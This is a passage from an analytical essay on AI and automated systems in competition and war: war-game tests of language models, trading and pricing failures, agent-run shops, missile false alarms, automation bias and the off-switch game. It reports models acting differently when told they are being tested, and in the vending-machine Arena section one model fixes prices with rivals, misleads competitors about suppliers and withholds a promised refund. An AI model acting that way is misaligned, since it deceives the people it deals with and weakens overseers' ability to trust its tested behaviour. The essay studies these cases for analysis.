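Each of these simulations is itself an incomplete model of war. Its designers chose the countries, the available actions and the scoring, and a real crisis will probably include an action they didn't list. This weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. A language model that gives conflicting answers to the same question is unstable whether or not the question resembles a real war, but one that avoids escalating may do so only because of something the simulation included or left out. Escalation rates, whether high or low, are harder to generalize to real wars because they depend so much on the simulation's rules.

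Models can also answer differently when told they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models how willing they were, from 0 to 100, to start a war. The prompt described the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost each as low or high. In half of the 12,800 trials, he added a sentence telling the model that he was testing it for alignment with human values. This sentence lowered average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model became less willing. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's average fell from 26.8 to 0.06.

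Without the added sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12, mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support.

Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone, and a careful tester would not announce the test so bluntly. But models also infer whether a situation is real, and they are sometimes wrong. Claude Mythos 5, for example, mistook a real company's systems for a simulation. Removing the sentence that announces the test therefore does not guarantee that a model will behave as it would in a war.

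Even a perfectly realistic test would need many runs. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in 30 English runs of Touchent's level contest, but a model that launched 9 percent of the time would have about a one in 17 chance of doing the same. In the earlier example of a province defended by an automatic deterrent, the chance of war had to stay below 0.5 percent. To be 95 percent confident that a model's failure rate is below that level, a tester would need about 600 runs without a failure. Those runs would also have to be a fair sample of the crises the model will meet, which nobody can list in advance.

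Results for one model may not apply to its successor. Chupilkin's panel included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but each trial was a single question rather than a long crisis, and none of these experiments tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon. Two models from the same company can also differ. In Touchent's game, when the model was already winning, switching from English to Japanese cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's launch rate from 53 to 13 percent, while Gemini 3 Flash's went from 79 to 85 percent. An owner who replaces a model should therefore repeat the tests, even if the new one comes from the same company.

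## What happened when companies let software compete for them?

Companies have let software trade, bid and set prices with real money for years, and some of the losses were large enough for regulators to publish the details. These cases show how such software performed in real competition, whereas nobody can compare a simulated nuclear crisis with a real one. A program can lose money because faulty code makes it do something its designers did not intend, or because it does what they intended but the market behaves differently from what they assumed when they modeled the competition.

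### Knight Capital's forgotten code

Knight Capital, a US broker, accounted for about a tenth of trading in American listed shares. One of its programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. On 1 August 2012, the program sent millions of orders that no customer had placed. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, set out the causes in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

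In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg used a count of the shares already obtained for an order to determine when to stop. In 2005 Knight moved the code that kept this count but did not retest the rest of Power Peg. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

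Seven servers handled the next week's orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it could not detect that the customers' orders had already been filled. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in others. It lost over $460 million.

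Knight had several chances to prevent this. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read such messages. Once trading began, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which started Power Peg there too. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop orders. If it had been, it would have halted the program almost at once, even if no one understood the fault.

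The previous October, a Knight trading desk had lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on leftover test data. Knight fixed that system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. According to NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*, Knight later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's losses that morning are good evidence for automatic limits and careful testing, but little evidence about whether software can judge competitors. The program that caused the losses contained no mistaken theory about other traders, and a complete theory of the stock market would not have helped.

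### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several percent within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. In their joint *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) traced the crash largely to a program that followed its users' instructions.

A mutual fund company wanted to protect itself against a fall in share prices by selling 75,000 E-mini futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It set its program to target 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. An earlier sale of the same size, in which the company also considered price and time, had taken more than five hours.

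| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| **2:32** | The program starts selling |
| **2:41 to 2:44** | The E-mini falls about 3 percent |
| **2:45:13 to 2:45:27** | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| **2:45:28** | The exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds, and the price then starts to recover |
| **About 3:00** | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

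The 9 percent rule assumes that high volume means plenty of buyers. That afternoon, much of the volume came from high-frequency traders, whose programs were buying contracts and quickly selling them to one another. Sixteen such accounts made almost a third of the day's E-mini trades but together rarely held more than 3,000 contracts.

Suppose, for illustration, that other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute, so the program begins by selling 900. If each contract it sells changes hands five times within the minute, the added volume makes the program sell more, but its sales level off at about 1,600 a minute. If each contract changes hands twelve times, the added volume makes the program sell more every minute until it has nothing left to sell.

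The damage spread to individual shares because many professional traders withdrew. More than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60 percent away from those a few minutes earlier, some at a penny or $100,000 a share, and the exchanges later cancelled them. High-frequency traders do not seem to have changed their behaviour during the crash. Each program could have passed a test alone on an ordinary day, since the trouble came from how the programs reacted to one another.

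One trader had been deliberately exploiting such reactions. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) describes a program that kept four to six very large sell orders just far enough from the market price that they would rarely trade. Other traders saw what looked like heavy selling, and the price fell. On the day of the crash, these orders made up 20 to 29 percent of all sell orders waiting in the E-mini market. The program changed them over 81,000 times, and only 81 contracts traded.

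Sarao admitted that he had added to the imbalance between buyers and sellers. But his program cancelled its orders at 2:40, just before the steepest fall, and economists who examined the whole order book thought it highly unlikely that he had caused the crash. His method threatens automated traders whether or not he caused it. A program that estimates supply from visible orders treats those orders as sincere, so a competitor who knows this can distort its estimate by placing orders he plans to cancel.

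### A forecast that turned into a bid

Zillow, an American property website, had long published computer estimates of home values. In 2018 it started using its pricing models to buy homes, renovate them and resell them. Zillow Group (2021) announced the end of the programme in November 2021. It had written down the value of its homes by about $304 million, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for, and it expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow had bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032. About a quarter of the staff lost their jobs.

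Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the unpredictability of house prices. Using a forecast to buy houses is also harder than publishing one, because sellers can refuse. Suppose every house on a street is worth $300,000, and the forecast is $20,000 too high for half of them and $20,000 too low for the rest. The company offers $10,000 less than its forecast, to leave room for profit. Owners who know what their houses are worth accept $310,000 and turn down $270,000. The forecast is right on average, but the company loses $10,000 on every house it buys. Economists call this adverse selection, and a test of the forecast against past sales would not reveal it.

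Investors who sued Zillow gave a different explanation, which the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington summarised in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024). They allege that Zillow was falling behind its rivals and started "Project Ketchup" to catch up. Managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7 percent, and purchases more than doubled in one quarter. Zillow also cut what it paid contractors, many of whom then did less work for it, so houses stood unrenovated and unsold. The court has not decided whether any of this is true. According to Real Estate News' *Heavy-hitters back Zillow's SCOTUS petition in securities case* (2026), the trial is set for 13 September 2027, and Zillow has asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling that lets investors sue as a group.

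Barton says the model could not predict prices well enough for how Zillow used it, but the investors say people overrode the model to increase volume and that this human control made things worse. The firm that counts only market share makes the same mistake. Neither account mentions a malfunction. Like the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, Zillow ended up with goods it could not sell at a profit, but it noticed in time to survive.

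### How pricing programs learn not to undercut

Knight and Zillow lost money, but pricing software can also do harm when it makes money, because a program told to maximise profit may find that the best way is to stop competing. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple learning programs can discover this strategy without being told to and without communicating with each other.

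In the basic game, two firms sell similar products and repeatedly set their prices at the same time. Each firm's program chooses from 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive level to just above what a monopolist would charge. It stores both firms' prices from the previous period, which can form 225 different pairs. For each pair, it keeps an estimate of the long-run profit from each of the 15 prices. The program therefore has a table of 3,375 estimates and no other information about the market.

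The learning rule, called Q-learning, corrects one number at a time. Suppose the table's estimate of the long-run profit from charging a certain price is 300. The program charges that price and earns 20, and the highest estimate for its new situation is 320. Profit one period later counts for 95 percent as much as profit now, so the new estimate is 20 + 0.95 × 320 = 324. The program moves the table entry 15 percent of the way from 300 to 324, which makes it 303.6. Early on, the program often picks prices at random to test them. Later it nearly always picks the price with the highest entry.

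Calvano and colleagues measured the programs' profits on a scale where 0 percent is what firms earn when they compete and 100 percent is what they would earn as a single monopolist. Two programs typically reached about 85 percent. The figure fell to 64 percent with three programs and 56 percent with four.

High prices alone might only mean that the programs had failed to learn how to compete. To test this, the economists forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other responded by cutting its own price, and both then returned to the high price over several periods. This response discourages undercutting, as an example with invented profits shows. If each firm earns 20 a week at the high price, a firm that undercuts might earn 28 in the first week and then 12, 14, 16 and 18 as prices recover. Its total over five weeks would be 88, compared with 100 if it had kept its price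 high. The programs had learned a punishment much like the threat that protects the shared fishery, but milder because it ends.

In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues used a harder game, in which each program sees the market price but not how much its rival produces. A low price can mean either that the rival has produced more or that demand has fallen. The programs still learned to keep prices high if they had enough time, but a fall in demand could set off a price war even though neither program had increased production.

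### Is this only a laboratory effect?

One objection is that the programs learn far too slowly for any company to put up with. In the main experiment, they took about 850,000 periods on average to settle down. That is more than 2,300 years for a shop that changes its prices once a day and about 19 months for one that changes them every minute, with prices partly random for much of that time.

A company could train its program in a simulator first, but it would have to guess what rivals are using. Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn took programs that had learned to keep prices high together and paired them with rivals from other training runs. Prices fell to the competitive level because each program had learned the habits of one particular partner. Limiting the strategies the programs could learn made cooperation more robust. High prices are therefore more likely if competitors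 use similar software, as they may well do if they buy from the same supplier.

Programs may not need threats to avoid competing. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated learning programs that trade shares on private information and found two ways for them to make excessive profits. One relies on punishment. In the other, programs abandon aggressive trading after a few unlucky results and never try it often enough to learn that it is profitable. If they all share this bias, they all trade cautiously and earn more than they would by competing, without understanding why.

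German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017, provide evidence from a real market. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden, lasting changes in behaviour, such as how often a station changed its price and how fast it reacted to a rival. Most of these changes happened around 2017.

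Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. For example, a station might buy it because a new road has brought more customers. The economists therefore looked at whether a brand's headquarters had adopted the software, which makes each of its stations more likely to adopt for reasons that have little to do with local traffic.

Adoption raised profit margins only at stations with a nearby competitor. If the software mainly helped stations predict demand, isolated stations should have gained too. The most telling results come from places with exactly two stations, where Assad and colleagues found in the 2020 working paper that margins did not change when one station adopted and rose by 28 percent when both did. The rise began only about a year after both had adopted, which fits with the programs needing time to learn.

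The economists inferred which stations had adopted the software, so some stations may be in the wrong group. Nobody has seen the software's rules or shown that it punished price cuts. Two of the economists, Clark and Ershov, say that adoption may have softened competition. Still, the pattern is hard to explain if the software only made each station more efficient.

The software worked for station owners. A 28 percent increase on a margin of 8 cents a litre is a little over 2 cents, which drivers pay. Most failures that worry owners show up in their accounts, but this harm falls on drivers. Owners have no financial reason to look for it, and a more accurate model of competition would make it worse.

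The objection about learning time is weaker for language models because they have already learned a great deal about business from human writing. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms in a game like Calvano's. In each of 300 periods, it set a new price after receiving recent prices and profits, along with its own earlier notes. Nobody told it to cooperate with its rival, but prices rose well above the competitive level.

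The models set higher prices when the prompt stressed long-run profit, and lower prices, though still above the competitive level, when it added that undercutting a rival usually sells more. Their notes showed more concern about price wars under the first prompt. A shopkeeper could write either prompt without thinking of collusion, and would probably not guess that the choice affected what customers pay.

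### Machines that run a shop

Running a business involves setting prices and making hundreds of other decisions that affect one another. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. In this trial, called Project Vend, the model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by chat, while people did the physical work.

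A language model put in charge of a shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost about $15 online, the model only noted the request for later. It sold metal cubes for less than they had cost and told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and customers learned they could save money by arguing with it. A model trained to be helpful is poorly suited to bargaining at the start, even if it understands profit margins.

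A second phase used newer models, better software for tracking costs, and a rule that the agent check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with losses became rare. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline, but it had the same weakness as the agent it supervised, and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. When journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* ran a similar machine in their newsroom, they talked it into giving away its stock, including a games console, and it lost hundreds of dollars.

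Andon Labs also built simulated versions of the business, which let it compare models over many months of trading. In Vending-Bench, a model starts with $500, pays a daily fee, finds suppliers by e-mail and restocks a vending machine. A second version, released in November 2025, lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds.

| Test | Player | Average final balance |
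|---|---|---|
| **Vending-Bench** | One person, one attempt | $844 |
| **Vending-Bench** | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 |
| **Vending-Bench 2** | Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 |
| **Vending-Bench 2** | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | $8,018 |

The first version's figures include the value of unsold stock and can't be compared with the second version's. The first version's averages also don't show how badly some runs failed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually made money, but in one run it mistakenly treated the business as closed and reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Later models stayed on task much more reliably. But Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in the second version, far more than even Opus 4.6 earned.

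In the Arena, a competitive version of the test, several models run machines at the same location. Opus 4.6 wrote to its competitors to propose common prices and raised its own when they agreed. This goes further than anything in Calvano's experiment, because the models discussed prices openly. Opus 4.6 also sent its competitors to expensive suppliers while keeping the names of good ones to itself, and sold stock at a large markup to a rival that had run out. In the single-player test, it promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send it. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance.

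The office shop lost money because its manager was too obliging, and the Arena's best earner succeeded partly by cheating others. Better results on the owner's measure therefore don't show that a model has become safer to put in charge. Opus 4.6 seems to have realised at times that it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently in a real shop, but that isn't safe to assume.

Customers may soon have agents too. In late 2025 Microsoft researchers built Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which customers' agents bought from businesses' agents. The customers' agents tended to accept the first acceptable offer, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better product. Some could also be manipulated by false claims. If agents shop like this, businesses have a strong reason to invest in speed, and a model of competition based on how people shop will be wrong.

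### Choosing a strategy

Most of these programs worked within a business that people had chosen. Felipe Csaszar, Harsh Ketkar and Hyunjin Kim (2024) studied the choice of business. They used material from a start-up accelerator and a business-plan competition, and found that language models could write strategies about as good as entrepreneurs' and assess them about as well as investors do.

This is an impressive result for ordinary analytical work, but the plans were judged against human opinion. Investors often back companies that fail, and a model that agrees with them may share their mistakes. Nobody tested the machine-written plans against real competitors. If a thousand entrepreneurs asked the same model for a strategy, they might receive similar advice and crowd into the same market. A judge reading one plan at a time would not notice this problem.

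Nicholas Otis and colleagues did measure business results, in an experiment in Kenya. They gave some small-business owners access to a GPT-4-based adviser over WhatsApp and gave others an ordinary business guide. On average the adviser made no difference, but owners who had been doing well before the experiment improved by about 15 percent, while those who had been struggling did about 8 percent worse. The two groups asked for different kinds of help, and the struggling owners tended to bring harder problems. Advice that looked good on paper was evidently not enough for owners who had trouble choosing which advice to follow.

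In 2024 Hamza Mudassir and colleagues at the University of Cambridge tested GPT-4o as the chief executive of a car company in a computer simulation of the American market. They also had 344 people, a mixture of students and executives at a South Asian bank, play the same simulation. Players made decisions on matters such as prices and product design, and tried to raise the company's value without being dismissed by a simulated board.

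GPT-4o beat the best human players on most measures, but the board dismissed it sooner. The researchers blamed its response to sudden shocks, such as a pandemic-like collapse in demand. GPT-4o had fitted its plans closely to the conditions it had seen, while the best students had grown more cautiously and kept room to change course.

The result is what one would expect from a program that optimises within an incomplete model, but it is thin evidence. It comes from GPT-4o alone, a model now more than two years old, in one simulation whose designers decided how severe the shocks were and how patient the board would be. With milder shocks, the same strategy could have looked brilliant. The data from 344 human players can show how unusual a human score is, but not how often GPT-4o would fail if it played again.

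## Can people supervise a machine that acts faster than they can judge?

The simulated board that dismissed GPT-4o could look at the company's results first. People who supervise missile defences or high-speed trading often have to decide before there are any results. A supervisor needs information about what the system is doing, a standard for judging it, enough time, and the power to stop it. Wiener's warning about machines that outpace their operators concerned time, but the other three matter as well. Knight Capital's engineers had 45 minutes and the power to stop the faulty program, but they misunderstood the cause and made the losses worse.

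An incomplete model mainly weakens the standard supervisors use to judge a system's decisions. Someone supervising a Go program that plays better than she does can't always tell a brilliant move from a blunder. But supervisors may not need to know the best move. The supervisor of an air-defence system mostly needs to recognise a few terrible mistakes, such as firing at a friendly aircraft, and facts from outside the system can help with that. Records of past alarms and shootdowns show when people had such facts and how they used them.

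### False alarms at NORAD

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), run jointly by the United States and Canada, analyses data from satellites and radars that detect missiles. It sends the results to other command posts, including the Pentagon's. During the Cold War, it also sent them to the command post of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled American bombers.

On 9 November 1979, a test scenario somehow got into NORAD's live warning system, and the displays showed a massive Soviet attack. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident in a report to President Carter, which Odom forwarded at the White House (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). NORAD's staff did not immediately recognise the attack as false. But SAC and the Pentagon also received data directly from the sensors, and within a minute officers there noticed that the display showed more than 200 missiles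 launched from submarines, while the radars were working normally and detected none.

Brown wrote that officers rejected the alarm in less than six minutes, though the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says NORAD took eight to be confident there was no attack. By then, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, the latter without the president aboard. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, recalling that the national security adviser was a minute away from calling President Carter when he learned that other warning systems had detected no attack. The adviser believed Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. People therefore corrected the machine in roughly the time the president would have had to decide. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported that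 months of testing had failed to reproduce the fault.

Seven months later, on 3 June 1980, the displays at SAC and the Pentagon showed another attack. The table uses the timings that Brown gave Carter in the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| **0** | SAC's display shows 2 missiles, then 200 |
| **Under 2** | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
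| **6** | SAC's display shows 2,020 missiles |
| **12** | The Pentagon's display begins to show 200 missiles |
| **32** | Officers end the emergency conference |
| **33** | SAC ends its alert |

Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, found that every command post had concluded within minutes that the warning data were wrong. The sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and they differed between command posts. A faulty chip at NORAD had been replacing zeros with twos in outgoing messages. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and looked normal, so its staff could not see what had alarmed the other command posts.

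The fault returned three days later while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. SAC crews started their engines again, and SAC took 17 minutes to end the alert even though NORAD had quickly rejected the data.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the people had done their job and that the country had not come close to nuclear war. Pavel Podvig is more critical in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). The officers could see that the sensors had detected nothing, yet they kept holding conferences about random numbers on a screen. Podvig suggests that their checklists gave them no option to distrust the display. He concludes that a human in the loop guarantees very little, because that person follows procedures that others designed around an assumption, in this case that the Soviet Union might attack at any minute.

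SAC's duty officer could doubt the display and still have to act on it, because his instructions were to alert the crews at any indication of attack. After June, SAC told him to compare NORAD's data with the sensors first under most conditions. This gave him a standard for judging the warning, which he would not have gained from a faster computer or a calmer temperament.

Rescues like these are easy to remember, so they are weak evidence of how often supervision works. Hart and Goldwater report that between January 1979 and June 1980, the command posts held 3,703 routine conferences, nearly seven a day, and another 147 about launches that might threaten North America. Only four alarms went further. Officers had plenty of practice at dismissing harmless signals, but no attack happened in those 18 months, so nobody knows how often they would have dismissed a real one.

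### Five missiles on a red screen

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the Soviet centre that checked warnings from a new satellite system. The computer reported one American missile, then four more, and rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled that no rule limited how long he could think, but that every second of delay left the country's leaders less time. He telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction, though he put the odds that he was right at 50-50. Twenty-three minutes later, no missiles had hit.

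Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the alert. He thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he was surprised that the alert had passed some 28 or 29 checks, and radar operators told him they saw nothing. The radar evidence was weaker than it sounds. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), Soviet ground radars could give at most about 15 minutes' warning, and the satellites were supposed to extend this to about 30. So the radars would have shown nothing for roughly the first 15 minutes of a real attack.

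This left Petrov relying mostly on his own idea of how a war would begin. His model was sensible, and it was right that night, but it was incomplete. An enemy could fire a few missiles first to destroy a command centre, or fire five by accident. If the computer had mistakenly reported 500 missiles, the same reasoning would have led him to believe it.

The popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war is doubtful, since Soviet planners had chosen to ride out an attack before retaliating. RFE/RL quotes a statement by Russia's mission to the United Nations that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States could consider using nuclear weapons on the evidence of a single system. The mission had an interest in saying so, but Petrov was certainly not the last safeguard. Forden and his co-authors think that sunlight reflected from high clouds caused the satellite's false alarm. The next year,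 the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the missile fields from a different angle, so that the same reflection could not cause a false alarm in both.

### Patriot and the friendly aircraft

The American Patriot system uses radar and computers to identify aircraft and missiles and can fire interceptors at them. In automatic mode, it fires unless the crew stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, the batteries apparently also destroyed nine Iraqi missiles. A third battery wrongly tracked another American fighter, and the pilot bombed the battery's radar.

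In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the shooting down of the Tornado. The Patriot's computer classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars and showed it heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent the coded query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. Their communications equipment had not arrived, so they couldn't see the wider picture of friendly flights. They had about a minute to decide, believed they were defending themselves, and fired. The investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

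In the F/A-18's case, too, the computer reported a missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that a commander ordered a battery to ready its launchers. The commander could have prevented the launch, but because the system was in automatic mode, readying the launchers caused it to fire.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, investigated until June 2004. Its full report is classified. According to SpaceNews, the board concluded in a public summary that the batteries had too much autonomy and that their operators should have had more say in choosing targets. It also blamed poor identification equipment and the failure to combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board's remark that the identification problem was "not exactly a surprise".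 An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) also listed jammed communications and "atrophied" skills as causes.

Friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles, which made the crews' task harder than they may have realised. Coalition aircraft flew roughly 41,000 sorties during the invasion. If a system mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false targets alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of the targets it called hostile would be friendly. A crew trained for heavy missile attacks could easily trust the computer too much when most of the traffic overhead was friendly.

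### When do people defer?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested it in 2024 with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answers.

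People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little about AI relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course might therefore do more harm than good, but the study does not prove this, because people who already know about AI differ from others in many ways. Participants also relied more on advice when the task was difficult, which is when supervisors have the weakest basis of their own for checking it.

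People can defer to a machine even after forming their own view. Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) ran a simulated drone mission in which participants had to tell enemies from civilians or allies in briefly shown images. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their answers more than half the time. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent.

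Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions in a data-entry task. People who had to correct any error they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag it. Requiring an officer to write a long justification for overruling a machine, but none for agreeing with it, may have the same effect. In 2026 Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave found a similar problem with reasoning puzzles. People with access to a chatbot were more accurate than people working alone when its answers were right, and less accurate when its answers were wrong. Immediate feedback and payment for correct answers reduced the problem but did not remove it.

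None of these experiments tested commanders in a crisis. Trained officers might do better because they know their equipment, or worse because they have come to trust it after years of good results.

Deferring to the machine can also be right. Suppose a machine identifies aircraft correctly 90 percent of the time and an officer 70 percent of the time, half the aircraft are friendly, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the machine is right about 79 percent of the time, so an officer who always overrules it will usually be wrong. But if firing at a friend is more than about four times as bad as letting an enemy through, she should stop the machine from firing whenever she thinks the target is friendly. Although she is the worse judge, her disagreement is useful because it comes from different evidence.

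All this assumes that the supervisor wants to stop misconduct. Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) found that delegation can change what owners ask for. In their experiments, people reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the numbers themselves. When they could instead set a machine's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, fewer than one in five stayed honest. Setting a goal let them get a false report without telling a lie or asking for one. The stakes were small, so the figures don't carry over to ministers or chief executives. But an owner who gives vague instructions to avoid knowing how the machine carries them out is unlikely to supervise it closely.

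### The off-switch game

"The Off-Switch Game" (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) models a machine that does not know how much an action would be worth to its owner. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the owner, who knows the action's value, either allows the action or switches the machine off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the machine waits and the owner always judges correctly and in time, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. A machine with the same goals as its owner therefore has a reason not to interfere with the off switch.

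A machine's reason to wait for a person's judgment depends on how uncertain it is that acting is safe. If it wrongly estimates the chance of harm at 1 percent, it values acting at once at 9.7 and waiting at 9.9, before counting any loss from delay. If it estimates that loss at even 0.5, it will act. A machine whose model omits a way the action could go wrong is likely to underestimate the risk like this, so it will calculate little benefit from consulting a person when it most needs to.

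The game also assumes that the owner can veto a harmful action in time. If his veto comes too late with probability d, waiting is worth 6 − 8d, so doing nothing is better than relying on the veto once d exceeds 0.75.

An owner who approves a harmful action out of deference does the same damage as one who answers too late. If his veto comes too late half the time, and he wrongly approves half of the harmful actions he reviews in time, three-quarters of all harmful actions go ahead. Waiting for him is then worth nothing, although it would be worth 2 with either fault alone.

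Much depends on what the machine does when nobody answers. The table compares a machine that acts unless someone vetoes the action with one that acts only if someone approves it. It again assumes that the owner judges correctly.

| Chance that the owner answers too late | Acts unless vetoed | Acts only if approved |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 6 | 6 |
| **0.25** | 4 | 4.5 |
| **0.5** | 2 | 3 |
| **0.75** | 0 | 1.5 |
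| **1** | −2 | 0 |

Requiring approval is better here because acting without review loses 2 on average. If the action were good 80 percent of the time, acting without review would gain 4, and the machine should proceed unless a person vetoes the action. This is why automatic fire may suit a Patriot battery under heavy missile attack but not one with many friendly aircraft returning overhead. The right default depends on the mix of targets, so someone has to notice when that mix changes.

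### What helps a late supervisor?

Designers can improve supervision in several ways. The next table starts from a baseline worth 2, in which the machine acts unless vetoed and the owner is too late to veto half the time. The effects are invented, so the ranking means little, but the figures show how each remedy works.

| Remedy | Assumed effect | Value |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | | 2 |
| **Choice among options** | Nothing happens until a person chooses | 3 |
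| **Hard limit** | Best result falls to 8, worst loss shrinks to 5 | 3.8 |
| **Rehearsal of stopping** | Veto is late a quarter of the time | 4 |
| **Slower action** | Veto is always in time, best result falls to 7 | 4.2 |
| **Independent sensor** | Blocks 90% of bad actions and 10% of good ones | 5 |

Independent sensors have the best support in the historical cases. They exposed the false alarms at NORAD, and better links to other sensors might have saved the aircraft over Iraq. Such checks work only if they don't share the machine's faults. The second agent that Anthropic put in charge of its shopkeeper was a separate program, but it was just as lenient. An enemy can also attack the comparison between sensors. Hart and Goldwater asked whether officers who were good at spotting stray data could have handled a real attack that began with such data.

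A hard limit works without anyone having to make a judgment at the moment of action. It helps in the example because it reduces the possible loss by more than the possible gain. A limit that halved both would only reduce the loss from unsupervised action from 2 to 1. The Army's briefing on Patriot recommended "procedural methods" of identifying aircraft, which usually means agreed routes, heights and times. Such rules would protect friendly pilots even if the computer classified their aircraft as missiles with high confidence, but an enemy who learned the routes could use them too.

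A machine can offer a person several options before anything happens, and the person can choose among them as Wiener's translator chooses among the machine's versions of a sentence. This suits decisions that take hours. In a crisis, an officer may pick the first option on the list, and she may not notice if the machine has left out the best one.

Rehearsal can help crews stop the system faster, provided they practise on false alarms as well as attacks. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew's training had covered generic threats but not how to recognise false alarms. Too many false alarms, however, can teach crews to dismiss real warnings. Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false warnings cause people to ignore a real one. Exercises therefore need to include attacks too, and instructors should count the attacks that crews miss as well as the false alarms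 they act on.

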